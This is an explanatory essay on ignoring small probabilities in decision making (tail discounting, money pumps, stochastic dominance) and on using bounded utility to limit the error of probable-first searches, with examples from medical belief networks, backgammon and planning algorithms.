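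Ignoring improbable states of the world, instead of improbable outcomes, gives the right answer here but can make preferences cyclic. Suppose a machine draws a random number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores states with a probability below 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing. B always pays $10. C pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1. The agent prefers A to B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is worth $20. It prefers B to C, because it ignores the 1% chance of drawing a 1, and $10 is more than $1. It also prefers C to A. In that comparison, a 1 and a 2 lead to different pairs of payoffs, so they count as separate states with a 1% chance each. The agent ignores both, and in the remaining states C pays $1 and A pays nothing.

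### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring outcomes that are extreme for the prospect in question, instead of outcomes that are improbable one by one. They call this tail discounting. In the form that Kosonen works out, it has four steps:

1. Order the prospect's outcomes from worst to best.
2. Remove a probability of ε from the bottom and the same amount from the top, splitting an outcome if the cut falls within it.
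3. Scale up what remains so that it adds to 1, and take its expected value.
4. If two prospects tie, compare their expected values without any cuts.

In the table above, let ε be 3%. The top cut removes the 1% chance of $100 and 2% of the $10 outcomes from A, and the 2% chance of $100 and 1% of the $10 outcomes from B. After both cuts, each has a 48% chance of $10 and a 46% chance of nothing, worth $5.11 after scaling. The full expected values, $6.00 and $6.90, break the tie in favour of B. Cutting both ends also solves the problem with the random number of years, because the average is half a year however finely anyone describes the outcomes.

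Tail discounting also handles some choices better than a bound does. A tail discounter accepts the coin flip that raises 10^10 happy years to 10^80 at the risk of one more hour of misery, because each outcome has a probability of one half, which is far too high to be discounted away.

Discounting runs into trouble at the threshold, ε. It ranks a chance just above ε of improving one life over a chance just below ε of improving 10^80 lives, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent. This goes further than ordinary timidity, because the slight fall in probability outweighs any gain even when the more probable payoff is tiny. The corresponding claim about suffering is that a slightly higher chance of one person suffering for an hour would be at least as bad as a chance, just under the threshold, of 10^80 people suffering for a year, which Beckstead and Thomas find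 untenable.

A tail discounter may still pay the mugger. If Pascal already thinks he has a fair chance of going to heaven, 10^18 happy days is not an extreme outcome for him, so tail discounting doesn't exclude it. He could instead discount the tails of gains and losses relative to the status quo. But Kosonen points out that a view that ignores background prospects in this way must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

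### A threshold from the length of a life

One standard argument for maximizing expected utility is that, over many similar gambles, the average gain will almost certainly be close to the expected gain. In the LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala tries to derive from this argument a threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. Sotala's example is a deal with a 10^(−21) chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. Someone who made this deal every second for 60 years would make it about 1.9 billion times, with about a 2 in a trillion chance of even one success. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability if you would expect fewer than one success from all the gambles of that kind you could take in your lifetime.

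In the post's example, a lifetime has 1,000 units of time, and each strategy repeats one action throughout.

| Action | Time taken | Chance of success | Expected utility per attempt | Expected successes | Lifetime score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 10^(−14) | 10^(Graham's number) | 3 × 10^(−12) | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

Graham's number is far larger than the number in Yudkowsky's threat, but action B still scores zero, and C is best.

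Sotala concedes that requiring one expected success is too strict, because people who followed the rule would not wear seat belts. The requirement could be a thousandth of a success instead, but then the agent's attitude to risk would set the threshold, rather than the length of a life. Another objection from the comments is that someone who expects to live 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that strikes every 80.01 years and devote everything to preventing one that strikes every 79.99 years. One commenter proposed selling 10,000 tickets to people who follow the rule. Each holder gets $1, except for one chosen at random, who must pay $20,000, so the seller makes $10,001.

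A diet might add a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each risk is negligible on its own, but if they are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is about 63%. An obvious reply is to pool similar risks. A person may expect less than one serious car crash in a lifetime but more than one serious misfortune of some kind. However, it is unclear how widely to pool, and nothing in the argument limits the pool to one person's life.

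Kosonen gives a case where discounting small probabilities would be disastrous. An asteroid is approaching, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of deflecting it. Suppose there are 10 million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance. If they all fire, the chance that all miss is about 1 in 22,000. But if every operator ignores a one-in-a-million chance, nobody fires. The operators could pool their chances, but then what each should do would depend on strangers whose actions they cannot affect. This resembles the ancient Egypt objection to bounded utility, and here it arises even when the chances are independent.

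### Clipping a whole policy

Pooling is simplest for an agent that chooses only once. In a proposal from AI alignment research, the agent chooses a complete policy, which fixes what it will do in every situation it might meet. For each policy, the agent works out the probabilities of different final utilities. It finds the level that utility has at most a chance ε of exceeding and the level that utility has at most a chance ε of falling below. It treats any utility beyond one of these levels as equal to that level, then adopts the policy with the highest average utility after this adjustment. In effect, each policy gets its own bounded utility function, with bounds that depend on that policy's probabilities.

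Suppose a coupon pays one unit of utility with probability 0.75ε and costs almost nothing. If the agent will see this offer only once, it declines. It buys both coupons if it will see the offer twice, because the chance that at least one pays is nearly 1.5ε. The agent would treat the million diseases the same way, since its policy determines the total risk.

But suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will offer a better coupon, which pays with probability 1.5ε. When the agent chooses its policy, the chance of winning this way is only 0.75ε, so its policy is to decline. The agent then refuses the coupon even after the offer arrives, although it would have accepted if the offer had been certain from the start. It is hard to accept that the agent should refuse because the offer might never have come.

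Delegation is also awkward. An agent might build simpler agents that clip each decision separately, but for their choices to match its own, it would have to give them a lower ε when they will see the first coupon twice and a higher ε when they may or may not see the better coupon. Some such simplification is unavoidable, because no actual agent could compare every possible policy.

### The d20 game and money pumps

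An opponent can exploit someone who ignores small chances. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a game against a friend who treats any chance of 1/20 or less as zero. You roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19 you pay him a penny, and on 20 he owes you more money than he has. He believes he cannot lose, so he keeps playing. The chance that he is ruined is above one half by the 14th roll and above 95% by the 59th, when he could have won at most 59 cents.

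A lower threshold only requires a die with more sides, though ruin then takes longer. With Monton's threshold and one roll per second, it would take about 60 million years on average. Smith and Monton have also answered a similar objection from the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs by saying that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The chance of a 20 in two rolls is 9.75%, so the friend should refuse to play a series, but he would still risk everything he owns for a penny on a single roll.

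Kosonen's main money pump needs no repetition. Suppose a tail discounter with ε at 1% faces an event with a 2% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the agent gets $1. If it does, a coin toss decides whether the agent gets $1 or loses $1 million. Beforehand, the loss has a 1% chance and falls entirely within the lower tail, which the agent ignores, so it values this prospect at $1. If the agent instead got nothing when the event happened, it would have a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. Ignoring the lower tail removes only half of that 2%, so the agent values this prospect at about 99 cents. It therefore prefers to keep the coin toss. Once the event has happened, however, the chance of losing $1 million is one half, and the agent would much rather have nothing.

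A trader can profit from this change of mind. For half a cent, he offers to let the agent keep the original prospect and never trade again. If the agent refuses and the event happens, he will offer to cancel the coin toss for free. The agent foresees that it would accept and so end up with the 99-cent prospect, so it pays the half cent. It could have kept the original prospect for nothing by refusing both offers. Instead, it has paid to give up the chance to cancel a coin toss for a million dollars, and it would pay the same if the possible loss were a trillion.

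The agent could plan to refuse the second offer and stick to its plan. This saves half a cent, but it means choosing an even chance of losing $1 million over getting nothing. Kosonen thinks no plan could make that reasonable. If the agent instead ignores its future choices, it avoids this money pump but is vulnerable to a reversed version. It can also end up accepting the kind of long shot it meant to ignore. With a threshold just below 1%, it takes a 1% chance of winning $10, then risks the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, then risks that on a 1% chance of $10 million, so its overall chance of winning the $10 million is one in a million.

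Another money pump exploits the jump at the threshold, where the agent will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small increase in probability. Kosonen considers this less serious, because the agent at least gets that increase for its money.

A similar problem arises if an agent disregards whatever it knows will not happen, rather than using a numerical threshold. Suppose it knows that a lottery ticket needing seven correct numbers will lose, but not that a ticket needing five will. It holds the five-number ticket. If it learned that it had five numbers right, it would no longer know that the seven-number ticket will lose, and would swap. Foreseeing this, it pays now to prevent the swap.

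In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) concludes that the coin-toss pump undermines discounting, and that much of the argument applies to other theories that violate Independence. This seems a more serious problem than Lin's trip to Long Beach, which required gambles with infinitely many prizes, because a discounting agent loses money on gambles with two or three outcomes. An agent that maximizes the expectation of a bounded utility function satisfies both Independence and Continuity, so neither pump works on it.

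### Requiring only stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney proposes a weaker standard of rationality that requires only stochastic dominance. An agent must not choose an option if another gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The donor in the earlier example can save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The sure rescue gives a higher chance of saving at least one person, and the gamble gives a higher chance of saving at least two. Neither dominates, so the donor may choose either.

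The requirement becomes much stricter if the donor cares about the total good in the world and is unsure how much there is already. Call the part that the donor cannot affect the background. For any target total, the sure rescue makes the difference only if the background falls short of the target by at most one life. A gamble with a chance p of saving y people makes the difference only if it succeeds and the background falls short by at most y lives. When the background is independent of the gamble, the gamble therefore dominates if, for every target,

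p × P(shortfall of at most y) ≥ P(shortfall of at most 1),

with a strict inequality for at least one target. If the background is spread out widely enough, a shortfall of at most y is about y times as likely as a shortfall of at most 1. The condition then comes down to whether p × y is greater than 1, which is the expected-value test.

How much uncertainty this takes depends on the gamble. Suppose the donor's estimate of the background is off by s lives on average, and the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. All three gambles below save 10 people on average.

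| Gamble | Smallest s at which it dominates saving one person |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of saving 1,000 | about 100 |
| 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 10^(−26) chance of saving 10^27 | about 10^26 |

If p is below about 1/s, the gamble never dominates, however many people it might save. *Exceeding Expectations* shows that an agent with enough uncertainty of the right kind must rank simple options almost as expected value does. This takes far more uncertainty for tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs than for ordinary gambles. The result also relies on the uncertainty having large tails. With a bell curve, none of these gambles would dominate the sure rescue. Tarsney has suggested that, in practice, the rule might let people ignore probabilities below roughly one in a billion.

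As *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes, stochastic dominance can still sometimes require a reckless choice. It also doesn't determine which option to choose when it permits several, and which options it permits depends on how much the donor knows about distant places. A donor who learned exactly how much good there was elsewhere could turn down all three gambles.

A ceiling on utility does not exempt an agent from these results either. An agent whose utility always rises with the world's total respects stochastic dominance, whether or not that utility is bounded. The donor with utility n/(n + 1,000) declined the 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people because the function counted only the people the donor saved. If a bounded function applied instead to the world's total, and that total was uncertain by several thousand lives in the way just described, the donor would have to accept the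 gamble.

### One gamble, two agents

To compare a bound with a threshold, suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed number of happy days and a small chance p of N happy days. The bounded agent has utility x/(x + 1,000,000) for x days. The discounting agent values every day equally and uses tail discounting with ε set to one in a million. Both start with nothing and ignore the background.

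| Sure alternative | Chance of N days | Bounded agent gambles if | Discounting agent gambles if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 in a million | N exceeds 1 million | N exceeds 1 million |
| 10 days | 2 in a million | never | N exceeds 10 million |
| 0.1 day | 1 in 2 million | N exceeds 250,000 | never |

The two agents agree in the first row. In the second, even infinitely many happy days could add at most 2 millionths to the bounded agent's expected utility, less than the roughly 10 millionths that 10 sure days are worth. The discounting agent's utility has no such limit, so it accepts the gamble if N is large enough. In the third row, the chance is below the discounting agent's threshold, so it ignores the payoff however large N is, even though taking the gamble means giving up less than two and a half hours of life.

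The bounded agent could also ignore an improbable branch without looking at the payoff, knowing that this would lower its expected utility by at most the branch's probability multiplied by the utility range. The discounting agent can't limit its loss this way because its utility is unbounded.

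## Searching the most probable branches first, with a bound on the error

A realistic decision tree has far more branches than anyone can examine. In a probable-first search, the agent examines branches in descending order of probability and stops before reaching them all. A bound on utility limits the error in the resulting estimate, even when the agent ignores thousands of branches, just as it limits what the agent can lose by ignoring one improbable branch. Sometimes the bound also proves that nothing in the remaining branches could change the choice.

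### The error bound

Suppose an option leads to a chance node, and the agent has worked out the utilities of some of its branches. Let S be the sum of probability times utility over these branches. The unexplored mass r is the total probability of the rest. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, the agent can calculate r without knowing what the remaining branches contain or how many there are. Each of them has a utility of at least L and at most U, so together they contribute between rL and rU, and

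S + rL ≤ EU ≤ S + rU.

The two limits differ by r(U − L), so any estimate between them is wrong by at most that amount, and the midpoint is wrong by at most half of it.

The bound holds even if there are infinitely many branches. For example, if utility runs from 0 to 1, an agent that has examined the first 20 prizes of the St Petersburg gamble knows the expected utility to within a millionth, because the remaining prizes have a total probability of 1/2^20. If utility were unbounded, examining those 20 prizes would put no upper limit on the expected utility.

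Examining a branch of probability p narrows the gap by p(U − L), whatever utility the agent finds there. The agent therefore gets the narrowest gap from a given number of branches by examining the most probable ones first.

If the agent has only partly examined the choices and chances that follow a branch, that branch has its own lower and upper limits. The agent combines these limits by working backward through the tree as usual, once using only the lower limits and once using only the upper ones.

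The limits don't cover mistakes about the branches the agent has examined. If its estimate of each examined branch's utility could be wrong by up to e, the agent must widen the limits by (1 − r)e on each side.

### When the search can stop

The agent has proved that an option is best once the lower limit on its expected utility is above the upper limit for every rival. Suppose utility runs from −1 to 1 and a sure option has a utility of 0.50. A gamble has a 0.6 chance of utility 0.7, a 0.3 chance of 0.4 and a 0.09 chance of 0.2, and the agent has not examined the branches that make up the remaining 0.01 of probability. The gamble's expected utility must be between 0.548 and 0.568, so the agent can prefer it to the sure option without examining those branches.

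| Branches examined | S | Unexplored mass | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.10 | 0.440 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.558 | 0.01 | 0.548 | 0.568 |

After two branches, the gamble could still be better or worse than the sure option. After three, its lower limit is above 0.50, so the gamble is better whatever the last 1% contains, and the search stops.

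An agent that runs out of time after two branches can still limit its loss by taking the gamble. It then gives up at most 0.50 − 0.44 = 0.06 compared with the better option, whereas it could give up as much as 0.14 by taking the sure option.

Suppose the floor is −100 instead of −1. After three branches, the gamble's lower limit is 0.558 − 1 = −0.442, so the search must continue. If further branches barely change S, the unexplored mass must fall to about 0.0006 before the lower limit reaches 0.50. In general, if a gamble is better than a sure option by d, this will be proven by the time r falls to d/(U − L). When comparing two partly explored gambles, r may need to fall to half that for each. Widening the utility range 50-fold can therefore mean that the unexplored mass must be one-fiftieth as large.

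If utility has no floor, no finite search can prove that the gamble is better, because some utility is low enough to reverse the choice however small the unexplored probability becomes. In the example, a utility below −5.8 in the last 1% would make the sure option better.

### Which bound each comparison needs

An agent needs only a lower bound on utility to prove that a gamble is better than a sure option, and only an upper bound to prove that it is worse. If the sure option in the example were worth 0.60, the agent could reject the gamble after searching three branches, because the gamble's expected utility is at most 0.568. This would be true even if the lower bound were −100 or there were no lower bound.

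Comparing two partly explored gambles takes both bounds. The agent has to show that

S_A + r_A × L ≥ S_B + r_B × U,

where A is the gamble it wants to choose and B is the rival. The function 1 − e^(−x/k) has a ceiling and no floor. An agent with this function can turn down a promise of vast rewards in favour of a sure alternative without exploring how the promise might come true. But if every one of its options leaves some probability unexplored, every lower limit is minus infinity, and it cannot prove any option better than another.

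The agent can tighten the error bound if it knows that some unexplored events would have the same outcome whichever option it chose. These events cancel when it compares the options, so r only needs to include the probability of unexplored events in which the options could differ.

### How quickly the unexplored mass falls

Researchers in medical computing used this kind of search in the late 1980s to calculate probabilities. The probability of a statement is a simple case of expected utility, in which an outcome has utility 1 if the statement is true in it and 0 if it is false. The range of utilities is then 1, so the error is at most r.

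Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (1989), in *Bounded Conditioning*, applied the idea to belief networks, which represent how the probabilities of many variables, such as diseases, symptoms and test results, depend on one another. Exact calculation can take too long to be practical when variables influence each other along several paths. Their method fixes the values of a few variables so that the rest of the network is easy to solve. Each combination of fixed values is a case, and the program starts with the cases that are most probable given the evidence. For each unsolved case, it assumes that the probability being calculated is 0 to get a lower limit and 1 to get an upper limit, so the gap between the limits equals the total probability of the unsolved cases.

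Horvitz and colleagues tested a network of 37 variables for intensive-care medicine. Fixing five of the variables produced 108 cases, each of which took about 5 seconds to solve, so a full solution took about nine minutes. The gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank roughly exponentially, and most of the narrowing came from the early cases.

A program gains more by starting with the heaviest cases when the weights are more uneven. Horvitz and colleagues considered 15 independent two-valued variables, which give 32,768 cases. If both values of every variable are equally likely, all cases have the same weight and the gap closes as slowly as possible. They compared this with variables whose more likely value has probability 0.75. The table adds a third column for 0.99.

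| Cases solved | r with 0.5 | r with 0.75 | r with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99997 | 0.987 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 0.9995 | 0.920 | 0.010 |
| 121 | 0.996 | 0.764 | 0.0004 |
| 1,941 | 0.941 | 0.314 | below 10^(−6) |
| 9,949 | 0.696 | 0.057 | below 10^(−10) |

If one of the two outcomes at each branch has probability 0.99, solving the 16 most probable cases out of 32,768 leaves only 1% of the probability in unsolved cases. If both outcomes have probability 0.5, the program would have to solve almost all the cases to leave only 1%.

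Poole (1993), in *The use of conflicts in searching Bayesian networks*, built a search for systems that nearly always work normally. One example is a circuit of 5,000 components, each of which works with probability 0.99999. The probability that everything works is about 0.951. Each component can fail in two ways, so there are 10,000 cases with a single fault, and adding them leaves about 0.0012 of the probability unexplored. The total number of cases has more than 2,000 digits.

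Evidence makes the search harder. If the circuit gives one wrong digit, the most likely explanations are single faults near that digit, with a total probability of only about 0.00002. If cases with a total probability of 0.0012 are still unexplored, they could make up 98% of the probability consistent with the observation, and the bounds on the probability of any particular fault are almost useless. This share could be as large as r/(q + r), where r is the unexplored probability and q is the probability of the examined cases that fit the observation. Poole's program dealt with this by discarding a partly specified case as soon as it contradicted the observation. It also used these contradictions to identify faults that could not explain the wrong digit by themselves, and postponed examining them.

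Other researchers looked for ways to direct the search or predict its length. In *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, Henrion (1991) searched for the most probable diagnoses in a very large network for internal medicine, choosing each step to reduce the maximum error. In *Error Estimation in Approximate Bayesian Belief Network Inference*, Castillo, Bouckaert and colleagues (1995) used a statistical model of the small probabilities to estimate what fraction of cases a program must examine to keep the error below a chosen value. This estimate helps in planning a search, but unlike r, it does not guarantee a bound on the error.

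### When delay has a cost

A doctor with a deteriorating patient may not want to wait for proof. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes a program, Protos, that weighs the benefit of narrower bounds against the harm of delay.

Suppose treatment raises a patient's utility by 0.55 if the patient has the disease and lowers it by 0.45 if not. Treatment is then better whenever the probability of disease is above 0.45. If the current limits on that probability are 0.5 and 0.7, the doctor should treat at once, because further calculation could not change the decision. If the limits are 0.2 and 0.6, further calculation could change the decision, because the probability may be on either side of 0.45.

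Horvitz's method uses the midpoint of the limits as the current best estimate. Here the midpoint is 0.4, so the best immediate decision is not to treat the patient. Suppose another minute of computing will halve the gap between the limits, from 0.4 to 0.2. The new limits must lie within the old ones, so the new midpoint will be between 0.3 and 0.5. Horvitz assumes that every value in this interval is equally likely. The new midpoint therefore has a 1/4 chance of being above 0.45, in which case treating the patient is better than not treating by 0.025 on average. The expected gain from the extra minute is 0.25 × 0.025, or about 0.006. The program should continue only if the expected loss from a minute's delay is smaller than that.

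This calculation can end the search too early because it looks only one step ahead. If the next minute narrowed the gap from 0.4 to 0.32, the new midpoint would lie between 0.36 and 0.44. It could not pass 0.45, so the minute would appear worthless, even though several more minutes might show that the probability is 0.6. Horvitz recognized the problem and gave Protos ways to look further ahead.

### Chance nodes in games: Star1

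Sorting by probability helps little when the branches are about equally likely, as they are with dice. The bound on utility still helps, because it often lets a program reject a move before considering every roll.

Game programs had long done something similar for games without chance. If you already have a move worth 7, you can ignore another move as soon as you find a reply that holds it to 7 or less. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard method, tracks two numbers. Alpha is the value the player can already secure elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the value the opponent can already hold the player to. The program can stop searching a node once it knows the node's value is no higher than alpha or no lower than beta, because the exact value will not affect good play by either side.

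Ballard (1983), in *The \*-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, extended this to chance nodes with a procedure called Star1. Suppose a chance node has N equally likely branches, of which the program has searched the first i and found values V1 to Vi. All final positions score between L and U. The program stops searching the node if

(V1 + … + Vi + (N − i) × U)/N ≤ alpha

or

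(V1 + … + Vi + (N − i) × L)/N ≥ beta.

The left-hand sides are S + rU and S + rL, with an unexplored mass of (N − i)/N.

In Ballard's example, scores range from 0 to 10 and a chance node has four equally likely branches, the first two with values 5 and 3. The node is worth at least (5 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2 and at most (5 + 3 + 10 + 10)/4 = 7. The program can skip the other two branches if the player already has a move worth 7 or more, or if the opponent can already limit the player to 2 or less.

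The same formulas show how precisely the program must calculate the next branch's value. Suppose scores run from −10 to 10, alpha is 4, and the first of three equally likely branches is worth 2. If the second is worth 0 or less, the node is worth at most (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4, and the program can drop it. The program therefore passes 0 down the tree as the second branch's alpha, and can stop searching that branch as soon as it establishes that the value is 0 or less. This can end the search at several levels at once.

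Ballard also pointed out that the program can choose the last move on the player's list without finding its exact value, once the lower limit on that value exceeds the value of the best earlier move. The search comparing the gamble with the sure 0.50 ended in the same way.

### Probing with Star2

Star1 uses the best score in the game as the upper limit for every roll it has not searched. Ballard's second procedure, Star2, replaces this limit with a smaller one that takes little computation. It applies when a chance node always leads to the same player's turn, as in backgammon. If the opponent moves after the roll, searching a single reply gives an upper limit on the roll's value, because the opponent will choose that reply or one that is worse for the player.

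Star2 first looks at one reply to every roll. In the four-branch example, suppose one reply after the third roll is worth 4 to the player and one after the fourth is worth 6. The upper limit falls from 7 to (5 + 3 + 4 + 6)/4 = 4.5. If the player already has a move worth 5, the program can reject the node.

Ballard tested both procedures on artificial trees. The player has N moves, each followed by N equally likely chance results, and the opponent has N replies to each result, which gives N^3 final positions. If the program considers everything in the best order, Star1 examines about 0.721N^3 positions when N is large, and Star2 about 1.721N^2. Star2 has to search the best move completely, which takes N^2 positions. For the other moves, it examines one reply to each of about 72% of the chance results. The figures for N = 20 show how much the order matters.

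| Procedure | Positions examined in the best order | Positions examined in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Star1 | 5,560 (70%) | 6,389 (80%) |
| Star2 | 677 (8.5%) | 3,341 (42%) |

Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls and about 20 ways to play each one, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by roughly 400. Ballard estimated from the best-order result that Star2 could reduce this factor to about 34. The random-order result suggests that a program that can't guess well which moves and replies to try first would do much worse.

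### Unequal probabilities and backgammon

When the branches have different probabilities P1, P2 and so on, the condition for rejecting a chance node becomes

P1 × V1 + … + Pi × Vi + U × (1 − P1 − … − Pi) ≤ alpha.

The expression in the last bracket is the unexplored mass. Exploring a more probable branch removes more of this mass, so the limits tighten sooner. Ballard suggested searching the more probable branches first, but warned that searching a less probable branch with an extreme value might settle the matter faster.

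*Search in Trees with Chance Nodes* (Hauk, 2004) gives the corresponding limits to pass down to the next branch. In the gamble from the earlier example, S is 0.54 after two branches. If the third branch has utility v and the floor is −1, the lower limit becomes 0.54 + 0.09v − 0.01, which is at least 0.50 as long as v is at least −1/3. The agent therefore only needs to know that v is at least −1/3, not that it is exactly 0.2.

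In backgammon, each of the six doubles has a probability of 1/36 and each of the other 15 rolls has a probability of 1/18. After 15 rolls, a program that searches the likelier rolls first has 1/6 of the probability left to search, while one that starts with the doubles has 1/3 left. This advantage is modest compared with the one Poole's search had in a circuit that almost never fails.

Hauk tested the procedures on 500 backgammon positions, using GNU Backgammon's evaluation function to score the positions where the search ended. At depth 5, which covers three moves and the two rolls between them, a full search took 315 seconds on average. Star1 took 259 seconds and Star2 took 21.

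Hauk thought 21 seconds was probably still too slow for tournament play. But Hauk, Buro and Schaeffer concluded in *\*-Minimax Performance in Backgammon* (2004) that Star2 let strong programs search to depth 5 under tournament conditions, up from depth 3, without discarding moves merely because they looked unpromising.

The deeper search barely improved play. When Hauk played versions of the program against each other at depths 1, 3 and 5, they won about equally often, because the evaluation function usually picked the same move at every depth. After Hauk added noise to make the evaluation less accurate, depth 5 beat depth 1 in about 65% of games. Star1 and Star2 limit the error from skipping branches, but the scores at the end of the search are still estimates, and how much a deeper search helps depends on their accuracy.

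Programs can also save work by reusing limits. Veness and Blair (2007), in *Effective Use of Transposition Tables in Stochastic Game Tree Search*, stored the lower and upper limits for every chance node their program had partly searched. If the same position came up again by another route, the program started from these limits instead of from L and U. They tested this on a board game in which a die determines the row or column where a player may place a piece. At depth 13, a full search examined 37.8 million nodes on average, Star2 examined 6.1 million, and Star2 with stored limits examined 3.9 million.

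### Upper limits from an easier problem

The error r(U − L) shrinks if the agent explores more of the probability or finds a narrower range for the value of what it has not explored. Star2 narrows the range by searching a single reply to an unexplored outcome. The agent can also lower U by solving an easier problem whose answer cannot be lower than the true one.

*Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Yuan, Wu and Hansen, 2010) applies this idea to influence diagrams, which are compact descriptions of decision trees. In a branch-and-bound search, the program finds the exact value of one choice and then drops every alternative whose upper limit on value is no higher. The AI researcher Judea Pearl had proposed the method for influence diagrams, but nobody seems to have implemented it before this paper, apparently because good upper limits were hard to compute.

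In the test problem, an agent starts at a random place in a maze and gets a utility of 1 if it is at the goal after the last move, and 0 otherwise. Its moves sometimes fail, and it has to infer its position from unreliable wall sensors. The simplest upper limit on the value of any choice is the highest possible utility, 1. This limit can't rule out any choice here, because no plan is certain to reach the goal and so every choice has a value below 1.

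Yuan and colleagues obtained better limits by assuming that the agent always knows where it is. Extra information cannot lower the expected utility of the best plan, since the agent could ignore it, so the value of the maze with known positions is an upper limit on the value of the real maze. It is also much easier to compute, because an agent that knows its position doesn't need to remember its earlier sensor readings.

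In one maze, a full search of the tree took almost 48 minutes for four moves, and the search with these upper limits took one minute. For five moves, the full search did not finish in three hours, while the search with limits took 33 minutes. Both searches found the best plan exactly. Yuan and colleagues then made the sensors perfectly accurate, which gave many branches a probability of zero, so both searches could drop them without error. For six moves, the search with limits then took 12 minutes and the full search took an hour.

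## Rare extreme outcomes that a probable-first search leaves out

An agent with bounded utility can work out how much its unexamined branches could matter, but the most probable branch isn't necessarily the best one to examine next. Probability alone determines the order only when every unexamined branch could have any utility between L and U. Often the agent knows more than that about a branch's utility. For example, a driver comparing two routes knows before any detailed planning that a red light means a minute's delay and a head-on collision might kill someone.

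### Probability times the gap

Suppose an option leads to three branches, and the agent already has rough lower and upper limits on the utility of each.

| Branch | Probability | Gap between its limits | Probability × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.949 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Setback | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Disaster | 0.001 | 100 | 0.100 |

The upper and lower limits on the option's expected utility are 0.159 apart. Examining the routine branch would narrow the gap to 0.150, and examining the disaster would narrow it to 0.059. The disaster should therefore come first, even though it is the least probable branch, if all three branches take equally long to examine. If the disaster took 20 times as long as each of the others, it should come last.

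A bound still limits how far the order can change. If the utility range is 100, a branch with probability p has a product of at most 100p. While the setback, with a product of 0.05, is still unexplored, the agent can postpone any branch with a probability below 0.0005 on that basis alone. An agent with unbounded utility has no such cutoff, because a large enough payoff could make any branch the most important one. These results follow from the error bound. Several planning programs use the same product to direct their searches.

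### Bounded real-time dynamic programming

McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon (2005), in *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming*, designed a program, BRTDP, for agents that want to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Since it works with costs, its upper limits are the pessimistic ones. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the expected remaining cost from each state, and improves them by simulating trips:

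1. Begin at the start state.
2. Choose the action that looks cheapest according to the lower limits, and update the current state's limits from those of the states that could come next.
3. Multiply the probability of each possible next state by the gap between its limits.
4. If these products add up to only a small fraction of the gap at the start (between a tenth and a hundredth in the experiments), end the trip. Otherwise pick the next state at random, with chances proportional to the products, and return to step 2.
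5. Go back along the path in reverse order, updating the limits of each state on the way.
6. Begin another trip, unless the gap at the start is already within the chosen tolerance.

With the three branches in the table, an ordinary simulation would visit the disaster once in 1,000 trips. BRTDP would choose it 63% of the time until it had narrowed the upper and lower limits on the disaster's value.

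The finished plan takes the actions with the lowest expected cost according to the upper limits. If those limits were suitable to begin with, the plan's expected cost is never above the upper limit at the start. Lower limits give no such guarantee. McMahan and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is at a cost of 1, or try for the goal at a cost of 10 with a one-in-ten chance of reaching it. Suppose the lower limit on the remaining cost is 10. Staying then seems to cost 1 + 10 = 11, and trying seems to cost 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so an agent relying on the lower limit would stay forever. Trying until it succeeded would cost 100 on average.

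One test used a simulated racetrack with 21,559 states, where the car had a 1% chance of a random acceleration at every step. The car could therefore reach almost any state, though most were very unlikely. Two rival programs had to visit every state before stopping, because they require a small error in every state the plan might reach. BRTDP visited 28% of the states and narrowed the limits to within the tolerance for only 10%. On a grid with similar noise, it finished up to 6.4 times as fast as one of these rivals.

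BRTDP must start from finite limits. McMahan and colleagues note that without them, a program may have to examine every state before it can prove anything about a plan's cost. They suggest supplying a worst-case cost of failure and a fallback plan that never costs more, such as waiting for help. For an agent whose utility is minus its cost, this sets a floor on utility. If the worst case were infinite, every unvisited state would have an infinite gap, and step 3 could not separate likely states from unlikely ones.

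A wide gap also matters only if narrowing it could change the choice. Once the agent has ruled out an option, it need not examine that option's branches, even if one contains a poorly understood disaster. *Iterative Bounding LAO*, by Warnquist, Kvarnström and Doherty, describes an algorithm related to BRTDP that picks states by how much examining them should improve the decision. The paper's own algorithm considers only the plan that currently seems best, and examines states in it whose estimated error, multiplied by the approximate chance of reaching them, is above average. On racetracks and a printer-repair problem, it needed to examine fewer states than BRTDP.

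### Hidden states

Often an agent can't observe which state it is in. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms and test results but not the disease. The search tree then branches on what the agent might observe. Ross and Chaib-draa introduced a method for such problems in 2007, called AEMS (Anytime Error Minimization Search). It next examines the node at the edge of the tree with the highest value of

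γ^d × P × (U − L),

where d is the number of steps to the node, γ is the discount factor, P is the estimated chance of reaching the node, and U and L are the limits on that node's value. In the more successful version, P is zero unless the agent would always choose the action with the highest upper limit on the way there.

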